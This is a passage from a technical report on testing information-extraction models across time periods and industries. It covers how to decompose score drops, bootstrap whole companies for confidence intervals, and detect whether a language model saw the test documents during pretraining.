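If a labelling rule has changed between the two periods, a reference model trained on new labels will learn the new rule, and the effect of the change will be counted as unsuitable training. Developers can measure this effect separately by labelling the new documents twice, once under each rule. Suppose the old model scores 90 on old documents, 87 on new documents labelled under the old rule, and 82 on those documents under the new rule. Then 3 points of the 8-point drop come from the new text and 5 from the new rule.

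This follows the decomposition in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), where Z₀ is the expected error on a text under the old relation between texts and answers, and Z₁ is the expected error under the new one:

Change in error = (average Z₀ on new texts − average Z₀ on old texts) + average (Z₁ − Z₀) on new texts

The statistical methods built on such formulas estimate the parts without labelling anything twice, but they mostly work on tabular data. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) notes that analysing text directly needs further work. For extraction, double labelling is simpler and probably more reliable.

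### Why a small gap can come with a low score

A model that performs equally badly on in-distribution and other data has no gap. This happens in BOSS, a benchmark built from 20 datasets for five tasks and introduced in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023). For entity recognition, the in-distribution data are Wikipedia sentences from Few-NERD, and the other test sets contain news (CoNLL), legal text (E-NER) and social media posts (WNUT). The table gives F1 for two fine-tuned models and two prompted models whose prompts included Few-NERD examples.

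| Model | Type | Few-NERD | CoNLL | E-NER | WNUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Fine-tuned | 79.9 | 69.1 | 48.0 | 45.5 |
| T5-3B | Fine-tuned | 46.8 | 48.3 | 56.6 | 35.0 |
| text-davinci-003 | Prompted | 48.6 | 57.1 | 46.3 | 42.1 |
| LLaMA-7B | Prompted | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Ranking the models from smallest gap to largest would put the best one, DeBERTa, last. LLaMA-7B has the smallest gaps in the table but is useless for the task. T5-3B also has smaller gaps than DeBERTa on all three shifted sets, yet DeBERTa scores 21 points higher on news and 10 points higher on social media.

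Yuan and colleagues also varied the size of the fine-tuned models, the number of training steps, the amount of training data and the number of adjustable parameters, then plotted the scores on shifted data against those on in-distribution data. For entity recognition, the points lay close to a straight line with a slope below 1:

Shifted score = a + b × in-distribution score, with b < 1

Each point gained on the in-distribution set then adds less than a point on the shifted set, so the gap grows as the model improves. With a = 0 and b = 0.6, a weak model might score 50 on the in-distribution set and 30 on the shifted set, and a strong one 80 and 48. The strong model is better on both sets, even though its gap is 32 points rather than 20.

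The relation was sometimes more complex. In question answering, scores on adversarial questions rose slowly at first, then much faster once the model was good at the original task. In natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, scores on shifted data fell, then rose, as in-distribution scores improved. The researchers suggest that mid-sized models learn a shortcut, such as counting shared words, that larger models no longer use. Even for entity recognition, the slope depends on which models are compared. It was 2.7 for Liu and Ritter's news taggers, which came from different generations of pretraining.

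The sizes of the losses in BOSS are not typical, because Yuan and colleagues preferred test sets on which a model's score dropped sharply. The schemas also differ between datasets.

### Why rankings change

Even when the models themselves stay the same, a change in the share of seen mentions can widen or narrow one model's lead over another, as with Gemini and Gemma, or reverse their ranking. Suppose model A finds 95% of seen mentions and 60% of unseen ones, while model B finds 88% and 75%. If 90% of the test mentions are seen, A has a recall of 91.5% and B has 86.7%. If only 40% are seen, A has 74.0% and B has 80.2%, which makes B the better choice.

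In BOSS, DeBERTa scored 33 points higher than T5-3B on Few-NERD but 9 points lower on E-NER. That reversal is hard to interpret because the benchmark's version of E-NER puts all legal entities in the "miscellaneous" class, so a model could gain or lose many points through its use of that one label.

Developers who choose between models using only in-distribution data may miss large differences. In BOSS, training DeBERTa with focal loss, which gives more weight to hard examples, lowered F1 only from 79.9 to 79.3 on Few-NERD, the in-distribution dataset, but from 69.1 to 61.0 on CoNLL, which is out-of-distribution.

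Chen and colleagues combined seven relation extraction datasets, and annotators matched the relation types of six of them to the 96 types in DocRED, a collection of Wikipedia passages. They report that DocuNet, one of the systems they tested, fell from an F1 of 67.74 on the validation data to 35.98 on the test data. They attribute the drop to choosing models on validation data. But both sets are random tenths of the same combined collection, so a change in distribution can't explain a drop of 32 points. The drop occurred for every model on the combined collection and for none on DocRED alone, which suggests a fault in the data or the scoring. The paper gives the drop as 33.69 points, but it gets that figure by comparing ordinary F1 on the validation data with a stricter kind of F1 on the test data.

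In their other, more useful experiment, they trained four RoBERTa-based models on DocRED alone, then tested them on held-back DocRED passages and on the whole benchmark without the training samples.

| Method | F1 on DocRED | F1 on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| ATLOP | 63.2 | 25.2 |
| DocuNet | 63.9 | 29.2 |
| EIDER | 64.3 | 27.4 |
| KD | 67.1 | 43.6 |

The best method on DocRED was also the best here, but DocRED scores greatly understated its lead. KD was 3 points ahead of the next method on DocRED and 14 points ahead on the benchmark, probably because it was also trained on a large amount of automatically labelled text. EIDER and DocuNet ranked in the opposite order on the benchmark from their order on DocRED.

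The benchmark datasets differ in text length and source as well as subject, so the low scores don't measure the effect of subject alone. DocRED passages average 198 words, while samples in the other datasets average 20 to 45. KD scored 62.2 on FewRel, which comes from Wikipedia like DocRED, and 0.6 on scientific abstracts. Still, the results support using a development set from a later period or a second withheld industry to choose models.

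### New inputs and familiar inputs in new proportions

Two models with equal gaps may need different remedies. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) found that pretraining helps when the new inputs could not reasonably have come from the training distribution, but does little when they could have and now occur in different proportions.

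Their mathematical argument concerns logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results. Assuming that the training error has a minimum and the learning rate is suitable, training ends with these weights:

Final weights = part determined by the training data + part of the initial weights that the training data cannot affect

If a classifier uses word counts as features and "premiums earned" never occurs in the training reports, no training example can change that phrase's weight, because its count is always zero. The weight keeps its value from pretraining, and good pretraining can make that value useful. "Charge" occurs often in the training reports, so the labelled examples determine its weight and any benefit from pretraining disappears.

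In the recession example from the start, the sentence about a €5 million charge stays the same, but its most likely label changes from restructuring to impairment. A better pretrained model trained on the same old labels would still predict restructuring. Training on recent labels or adjusting for the new label frequencies would correct this.

In experiments on images, Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted a line relating in-distribution scores to scores on shifted data for models trained from scratch. They then measured how far above this line pretrained models scored. Pretrained models scored well above it when the test images were upside down or had a colour tint absent from training. They were almost on the line when only the class frequencies changed, or when a tint associated with certain classes in training was no longer associated with them. On a newly collected version of the original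 test set, none of 55 pretrained models scored more than 1.8 points above the line.

Nobody has established that the rule holds for extraction, but it fits the results on tweets, where pretraining limited the decline and newer labels still helped. Real documents also mix the two kinds of shift, so *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) divides a drop in performance into three parts: more of the hard examples that were already common in training, a changed relation between inputs and answers, and poor performance on examples that were rare or absent in training. For extraction, scoring seen and unseen mentions separately gives a rough version of this division without statistical modelling.

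### What to report

Readers need the scores and conditions behind a gap to interpret it. Here is an invented report for the model from the beginning of this section, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Reports up to 2022 | Reports from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| F1, old model | 90 (88–92) | 82 (78–86) |
| F1, reference model trained on 2025 reports | – | 86 (83–89) |
| Share of mentions seen in the old training data | 70% | 55% |
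| Old model's recall on seen mentions | 95% | 92% |
| Old model's recall on unseen mentions | 80% | 72% |
| Agreement between two annotators (F1) | 95 | 93 |

The old model's overall recall falls from 90.5% to 83.0%. If its recall on seen and unseen mentions had stayed the same, the lower share of seen mentions would have reduced overall recall to 88.25%, a loss of 2.25 points. The other 5.25 points come from lower recall on both kinds of mention, so the larger share of unfamiliar names explains only part of the loss.

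Developers should measure annotator agreement on each test set to see how consistent the labels are. If agreement is much lower on the new documents, ambiguous text or unclear guidelines may explain part of the difficulty. High agreement rules out this explanation but not others. For example, the models did worst on the cleaning company's accident reports, where the experts agreed most.

Agreement between annotators also can't be measured when there is only one, as in the earnings-call study. Aavang and colleagues instead checked, for each prompted model, 100 extractions that matched no annotation, and found that 18% to 32% were valid. Gemini 3 Pro had 771 unmatched extractions, and 26% of those sampled were valid. This suggests that the model found about 200 correct facts the expert had missed, compared with 934 annotated ones, so its measured precision was too low.

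An average can hide a large loss in a small group. An overall loss of 4 points could be 4 points across all documents, or 20 points in a fifth of them and none in the rest. Searching for such groups after seeing the scores exaggerates their losses, as does picking the industry with the largest loss. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, experts set a minimum group size and a minimum loss in advance, which is a sensible rule for scores by label or industry too.

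### Why resampling single mentions is misleading

The intervals should come from resampling whole documents, or whole companies if each has several documents in the test set. The usual method is the bootstrap:

1. For each company, count the correct extractions (C), the wrong ones (W) and the missed items (M).
2. Draw as many companies as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
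3. Add up the counts for the companies drawn and compute F1 = 2C / (2C + W + M).
4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

Resampling single mentions would treat each one as independent evidence. But if a model misreads how Brennick Cement presents its revenue, it will probably make the same mistake in every Brennick report, so forty mentions from one company provide much less evidence than one mention from each of forty companies.

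The size of the error is easy to work out for recall. Suppose each of n companies has m mentions, overall recall is p, and the correlation between the results for two mentions from the same company is ρ. Each company's results then have m individual variances and m(m − 1) covariances, which gives:

Standard error = √( p(1 − p) / (nm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] )

If 50 companies have 40 mentions each and recall is 80%, treating the 2,000 mentions as independent gives a standard error of 0.9 points. If ρ is 0.2, the factor in square brackets is 8.8 and the true standard error is 2.7 points. The 95% interval widens from 78.2–81.8% to 74.8–85.2%, so a 4-point loss that looked certain could be due to chance.

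The same mistake can occur with human judgements. Aavang and colleagues report a precision of 79.67% for their combined system, based on 600 judgements. Three evaluators each checked 200 extractions, but 100 of these were the same for all three, so the judgements cover only 400 different extractions. Significance tests on pairs of datasets have a similar weakness. Li reports that differences in labels were most clearly associated with lost F1 (p < 0.0001), followed by differences in sentence meaning (p = 0.002) and word frequency (p = 0.042). But the pairs come from only 12 datasets, each used in many pairs, so these p-values are probably too small.

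To calculate an interval for the gap, developers can resample the old and new test sets separately and subtract the scores if the sets contain different companies. If the same companies appear in both, each draw should include a company's reports from both periods. To compare the old model with the reference model, developers should use the same draws for both models, because a report that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. The difference between the models is then more precise than either score alone.

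The bootstrap does not measure variation from training. Developers can estimate part of that variation by repeating the training with different random seeds and reporting the spread in scores. The bootstrap also works poorly with very few units, because a handful of companies can't represent the variety among all the others. With ten transcripts, as in the earnings-call study, publishing the score for each transcript is better.

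## Do these test sets still work for large language models?

These test sets work much as well for fine-tuned language models as they do for older extractors, but they measure less for prompted models, because the pretraining text may well cover the "later" years and "unfamiliar" industries.

### What "later" and "unfamiliar" can mean

Pretraining text may include the test document, which is likely for anything public, such as a company filing. It may also include the labels, if the benchmark is online, or a later account of the same facts, such as a newspaper article on the company's results. In each case the model can return a correct figure that it would otherwise have misread.

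Even a filing published after the cutoff, the date on which a model's pretraining text ends, may contain figures from that text, because annual reports repeat figures from earlier years.

A language model can learn from up to three bodies of text, and a test document can be new relative to any of them.

| What the model learned from | A document is "later" if it is newer than | An industry is "unfamiliar" if it is | Who can check |
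|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The pretraining cutoff | Rare or absent in that text | Usually only the company that built the model |
| Fine-tuning data | The newest labelled example | Absent from the labelled examples | The developers who fine-tuned it |
| Examples in the prompt | The newest example | Absent from the examples | Anyone who has the prompt |

Suppose a prompt contains five examples from 2020 reports, the test reports are from 2023, and the model's pretraining data runs into 2025. The test shows whether old examples mislead the model. It gives little evidence of how well the model will do on next year's reports, which can't have been in its pretraining data.

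Training text collected from the web covers almost every industry, so testing a prompted model on a new industry mostly tests its prompt. This can still be useful, because developers who wrote their field definitions while looking at bank reports may find that the definitions don't fit a hospital's accounts. Private documents such as maintenance logs are different, because a model's training data may include few of them even if it covers the industry well.

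### When did pretraining end?

A developer who wants test documents from after the cutoff first has to find out its date. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues tried to determine it in *LLMLagBench* (2025). They asked language models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, such as the date on which an actor died, and had another model score each answer from 0 to 2. They then used an algorithm to look for dates at which the average score dropped suddenly.

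The measured cutoff dates often differed from the dates in developers' declarations or the models' responses. Grok-4's declared cutoff of November 2024 fits the measured drop, but the model's response when asked was November 2023. For GPT-OSS-120B, the declared cutoff is July 2024, the measured cutoff is September 2023, and the model's response was September 2021.

Some models have no single cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its developers updated it with a more limited selection of recent text. Part of each drop may come from refusals, since a model can decline to answer questions about events covered in its training data. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 47% of the questions from the middle period.

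A test document from 2024 is therefore neither clearly old nor clearly new for such a model. Using only documents from after the model's release is safer, but a company that offers a model only through its own servers can update it later.

### Known facts and recent dates

Even with a reliable cutoff, a model may score lower on newer text because it doesn't know the facts or because it handles recent dates badly. Amalvy and Huang separated these two causes in *Beyond Known Facts* (2026) by inventing facts about the future.

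The researchers started from YAGO 4.5, a public database that records, for example, when a footballer joined a club. A program called TLogic learned rules from the database's dated facts and used them to predict new facts for each day of 2026. The researchers removed impossible predictions, such as a city supervising a doctoral student, which left 4,209 facts. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model, then wrote a short news item about each one, as well as news items about real facts from 2022. Both sets of texts were new, so a tested model might have seen the facts before but not the wording.

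The task was to extract who did what, with whom or what, and when. The researchers tested Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 alone and as part of a system called EDC. In EDC, Mistral extracts the facts, and GPT-3.5-turbo and an embedding model help match them to a fixed list of relations. For the control, the researchers changed only the years in the texts. The table gives F1 scores for texts with one fact each, under the strictest matching rule.

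| Facts | Year in the text | Mistral alone | EDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, from 2022 | 2022 | 67.87 | 72.90 |
| Real, from 2022 | 2026 | 65.85 | 72.16 |
| Invented | 2022 | 64.72 | 70.45 |
| Invented | 2026 | 61.88 | 70.08 |

Mistral by itself scored 6.0 points lower on the invented 2026 facts than on the real 2022 facts. Changing only the year accounts for 2.0 to 2.8 of those points, depending on which facts are used. The other 3.2 to 4.0 points remain when both sets of texts carry the same year, and Amalvy and Huang attribute them to the model not having seen the invented facts before. For EDC, the total gap was 2.8 points, and the year made no statistically significant difference.

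The 2.8-point difference for invented facts is a better estimate of the effect of dates than the difference for real facts. Changing the date of a real transfer from 2022 to 2026 makes it false and also less familiar, whereas an invented fact is unfamiliar with either date.

The rest of the gap is harder to interpret. The researchers matched the two sets by relation type and time of year, but don't report matching them by how well known the people and clubs were. Rarer names could lower the score on the invented facts even if knowing a fact in advance made no difference.

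In longer texts with two to four facts, the gap shrank to about 1 point for both systems. The researchers suggest that the extra context makes extraction easier. Real reports have far more context than either kind of text, so the gap there is probably smaller than in single-fact texts.

Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Larger models store more facts, which could widen the gap, but they also extract information more accurately, which could close it. The experiment is good evidence that exposure to facts can matter even when the documents are new, but it is a poor guide to how many points that exposure would add to a current model's score.

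### Which parts of extraction depend on prior knowledge?

An earlier experiment suggests that prior knowledge matters less for finding a name than for identifying what it refers to. Lu, Pan and colleagues built the test set for *PIVOINE* (2023) from Wikipedia articles that appeared between June 2022 and March 2023. These articles mention both entities that were already in the Wikidata database at the end of May 2022 and entities added later, so the two groups can be compared on text from the same period.

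ChatGPT, prompted without examples, found 59.3% of the mentions of older entities and 58.9% of the mentions of newer ones. When it had to give the entity's standard title, its recall was 31.8% for older entities and 23.8% for newer ones. Its recall for relations fell from 34.1% to 27.1%. PIVOINE-7B, which the researchers fine-tuned on older Wikipedia text with labels from Wikidata, fell from 83.7% to 71.7% on mentions and from 79.4% to 36.1% on relations.

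ChatGPT's flat recall on mentions makes sense because the model only has to copy the name from the text, while a standard title may not appear there. The newer entities are probably also more obscure, so not all of the loss is due to their being new. The models are out of date, but the distinction between copying a name and supplying a standard title is still useful. Prior exposure should inflate scores most for fields that require some interpretation or outside knowledge, and least for those a model can copy.

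### From news to hospital notes

An in-distribution score can mislead developers about a prompted model for reasons besides exposure. *Evaluating Multi-Dimensional Generalization of Large Language Models in Temporal Extraction Tasks* tested 42 combinations of six models and seven prompting methods. The base task was to find time expressions ("Monday") and events ("announced") in news sentences. The other tests altered the wording, replaced vocabulary, used whole documents or hospital notes, or required models to extract times and events together.

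Combinations that did better on the base task usually did better on the other tests too, especially for time expressions. The exception was events in hospital notes, where the combinations' ranking was negatively correlated with their ranking on the other tests. The table shows F1 for three of the models. "Examples" means a prompt with labelled news sentences and no written rules, and "rules" means a prompt with a written definition and no examples.

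| Model and prompt | Events, news | Events, hospital | Times, news | Times, hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, examples | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, rules | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 235B, examples | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 235B, rules | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, examples | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, rules | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.76 |

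A developer who picked the best combination for events in news would have picked one of the worst for hospital notes. Larger models didn't do better on hospital notes either. When given examples, Mistral's 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.68 on events in news and 0.44 on events in hospital notes, while its 123-billion-parameter model scored 0.82 and 0.32.

The paper acknowledges that pretraining may have included some of the base data but argues that the drops are still informative. That argument is weak, because a model that had seen the news corpus but not the hospital notes would show a drop for that reason alone. The time expressions are better evidence against this explanation, because they come from the same two collections and every score for them in the table is higher on the hospital notes.

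A difference in labelling is a more likely cause. The most frequent event in the news data is "said", while the hospital annotators often labelled "admission" and "discharge" as events, and even labelled "the floor" as one 43 times. Most errors were omissions, and the models missed 67% to 80% of the labelled hospital events. A model that follows a news definition of an event would leave out many of them. Llama's score fell just as far without news examples in its prompt, so the examples can't be the main problem. A fairer test would give the models the hospital annotators' definition.

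### A fine-tuned model that always gave the same date

Fine-tuning adds a second problem, because training a language model on a narrow set of labelled examples can make it worse at something it already did well. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), for example, Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues used 2,998 synthetic US bank checks to fine-tune models that read document images, training them to extract the payee, amount, date and bank. They then tested four of the models on 750 other checks from the same generator and on 400 Indian-style checks from a public dataset.

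| Fine-tuned model | F1, US checks | F1, Indian-style checks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.983 | 0.593 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.906 | 0.788 |
| SmolVLM-500M | 0.854 | 0.001 |
| SmolVLM2-256M | 0.726 | 0.000 |

On the Indian-style checks, SmolVLM2-2.2B kept 87% of its F1 and overtook the model that had been best on the US checks. The paper calls this an out-of-distribution test, which in this report's terms is a source shift. The Indian-style checks have a different design, come from different banks and put the day before the month in dates. They are from the same industry, and nothing suggests that their age matters.

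Qwen2.5-VL-3B lost 39 points. Every check in its training data was dated 2024, and the model gave the date "06/05/2024" for all 400 Indian-style checks. The random test set couldn't reveal this problem, because Patel and colleagues drew its values from the same table as the training data. Even a small test on checks from other years would have revealed it.

The dates don't explain the whole loss. If a model gets every date wrong but the other three fields right, its F1 is 0.75, so date errors can account for at most 25 of the 39 points lost. The other fields must account for at least 14, assuming that the scorer still counted four fields per check. The bank field may account for some of these, since the training data contained only three banks. Before fine-tuning, the same model scored 0.847 on the US checks. Testing that version on the Indian-style checks would show how much of the loss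 fine-tuning caused.

The paper also reports what it calls a cross-industry test on insurance forms. Before the test, the researchers fine-tuned the models again on 4,000 of these forms. The test therefore shows that the method works for another industry, but it doesn't show that a model trained only on checks would work there.

### Testing on documents from after the cutoff

The most direct remedy for prior exposure is to test on documents written after pretraining ended. Shafqat, Patterson and Liss included such a check in *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework* (2026), which compares GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM on documents about AI and work. They found no evidence that prior exposure had inflated the results. But the task was to extract details such as the title, author and publisher, which a model can mostly copy from the page. The result may not hold for fields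 that need more interpretation, and newer documents can also be easier to extract information from.

New documents need new annotation, and they are no longer new once a company trains its next model on them. Developers who compare several models also have to wait for documents published after the latest training cutoff, which leaves a short test period and few documents. Nor can they use documents from 2020 to measure how a 2026 model would have done without having read about 2020.

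Synthetic documents avoid the wait. Amalvy and Huang spent less than ten dollars generating the texts for their 2026 dataset, and they can produce more for later years. However, synthetic texts are less realistic, and nine of the 50 multi-fact texts that Amalvy and Huang checked by hand were not fully consistent.

*ExtractBench Pro*, a benchmark that Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) published in November, applies the idea to business documents. It has 100 generated documents from seven domains, including finance, healthcare and law. Claude Opus 5.5 extracted 61 of them without error and had an average F1 score of 93.1, while GPT-6 Astra extracted 59 without error and averaged 96.3. Current systems can therefore extract most values correctly from documents they can't have memorised. Many of the errors came from rules specific to one document. In one hotel statement, for example, a company booking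 for 11 or more clients counts as "hosted", whatever form the company used.

The researchers kept the documents on which trial systems failed, so these scores don't measure ordinary performance. The researchers also work for the company that sells LlamaExtract, which was one of the systems compared and extracted 56 documents perfectly.

No extraction benchmark from late 2026 seems to report how current systems do by year or by industry. *ExtractBench Pro* breaks down its main results by type of difficulty, such as charts or custom terminology. A breakdown by domain would be very uncertain. With about 14 documents in each domain and a success rate of 61%, the standard error would be √(0.61 × 0.39 / 14), or 13 percentage points.

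### Models that stopped reading on a known date

Researchers can also control what a model has seen by pretraining it only on text up to a chosen date. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues did this in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) for research in finance, where a model that has read about a market crash can't fairly be tested on predicting it. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text in chronological order, and saved a version for the end of each year from 2013 to 2024.

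A version from 2018 can't have been trained on a filing from 2020 or any later account of it. Developers could fine-tune it on labels up to 2018 and test it on every year since. This would restore the clean time split that older extractors had. They would also need to keep later events out of the fine-tuning data, since a single instruction could reveal one. Kelly and colleagues filtered these data too, and in the largest instruction set, their filters for date, length and language removed 15% of the examples.

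Date-limited models are weaker, and the researchers' results suggest a larger loss than the very small one they describe. Across seven tests of common-sense reasoning, their 4-billion-parameter model from 2024 averaged 58.1%, compared with 69.2% for Gemma-3-4B, an unrestricted model of the same size, and 58.5% for Gemma-3-1B, which has a quarter of the parameters. After fine-tuning on instructions, the date-limited model averaged 31.3% on a test of following instructions such as length limits and required keywords. Extraction prompts depend on this ability, so these models would probably need fine-tuning on extraction labels to be of much use.

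Nobody seems to have tested this for extraction yet. The closest experiment is in Brini's *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* (2026), which trained small models to find the passage that answers an analyst's question. Brini trained a version for each cutoff year from 2010 to 2024 and held the same 10% of the 412,248 calls out of training for every version. No version was trained on the test calls, but later versions were trained on other calls from the same period.

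In a series where each version continued training from the previous one, a version that had read calls from the test year did better than the version available at the time of those calls. The later version had also trained for longer, so Brini trained the earlier version for just as long on calls it had already read, and this brought no such gain. But in a second series, where every version started from scratch and read the same amount of text, later versions had no net advantage. The size of the effect depends on how the models were trained, and it is unknown for extraction.

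Brini also split every number into digits, because a model could otherwise tell older texts from newer ones by how their years are split. If a tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces for the model, learns from whole numbers in old calls, it stores "2008" and "2015" as single pieces but splits "2019" and "2024" in two.

### Robustness or prior exposure?

A prompted model can have a small gap because it handles new text well or because its pretraining included all of the text. The prompted models that Ong and colleagues tested had small gaps, for instance, but these don't show whether pretraining included the sustainability reports. The same doubt applies to Gemini 3 Pro's lead on earnings calls if its pretraining included those transcripts.

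Comparing two models can separate the explanations. Model A's cutoff falls between the older and the newer test documents, and model B's falls after both:

Effect of exposure = (A on old − A on new) − (B on old − B on new)

Suppose model A scores 90 on reports from before its training cutoff and 84 on later ones, while model B, whose training data could include both sets, scores 92 and 90. B's 2-point drop estimates how much harder the newer reports are, so the other 4 points of A's 6-point drop estimate the effect of not having trained on them. If A had also dropped only 2 points, that would be a sign of robustness.

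The calculation assumes that the two models differ only in their training text. This is rarely true of two commercial models. The newer one is usually better in general, so it may lose less performance on difficult text. Two versions from a date-limited series come much closer to meeting this assumption, especially with a control like Brini's for longer training. Developers would fine-tune both on the same labelled reports and test them on the same documents.

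Some cheaper checks need only one model:

- Developers can ask for each value without supplying the document. If the model gives a company's exact revenue anyway, it has seen the figure before, and they can score such items separately. A wrong answer doesn't prove that a figure is new, because a model may recognise a value that it can't recall unaided.
- They can change names and amounts in the document and see whether the model returns the original ones. Taillé and colleagues did something similar when they swapped killers and victims. The changes have to be consistent, or a table will no longer add up and the model may have good reason to give a different answer.

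A score isn't always misleading when the model has already seen the test documents. A company extracting data from an archive of public filings will benefit from whatever the model has memorized about them, just as it would from familiar templates. The score is too high only when the documents will be new to the model, as with next year's filings and most private documents.
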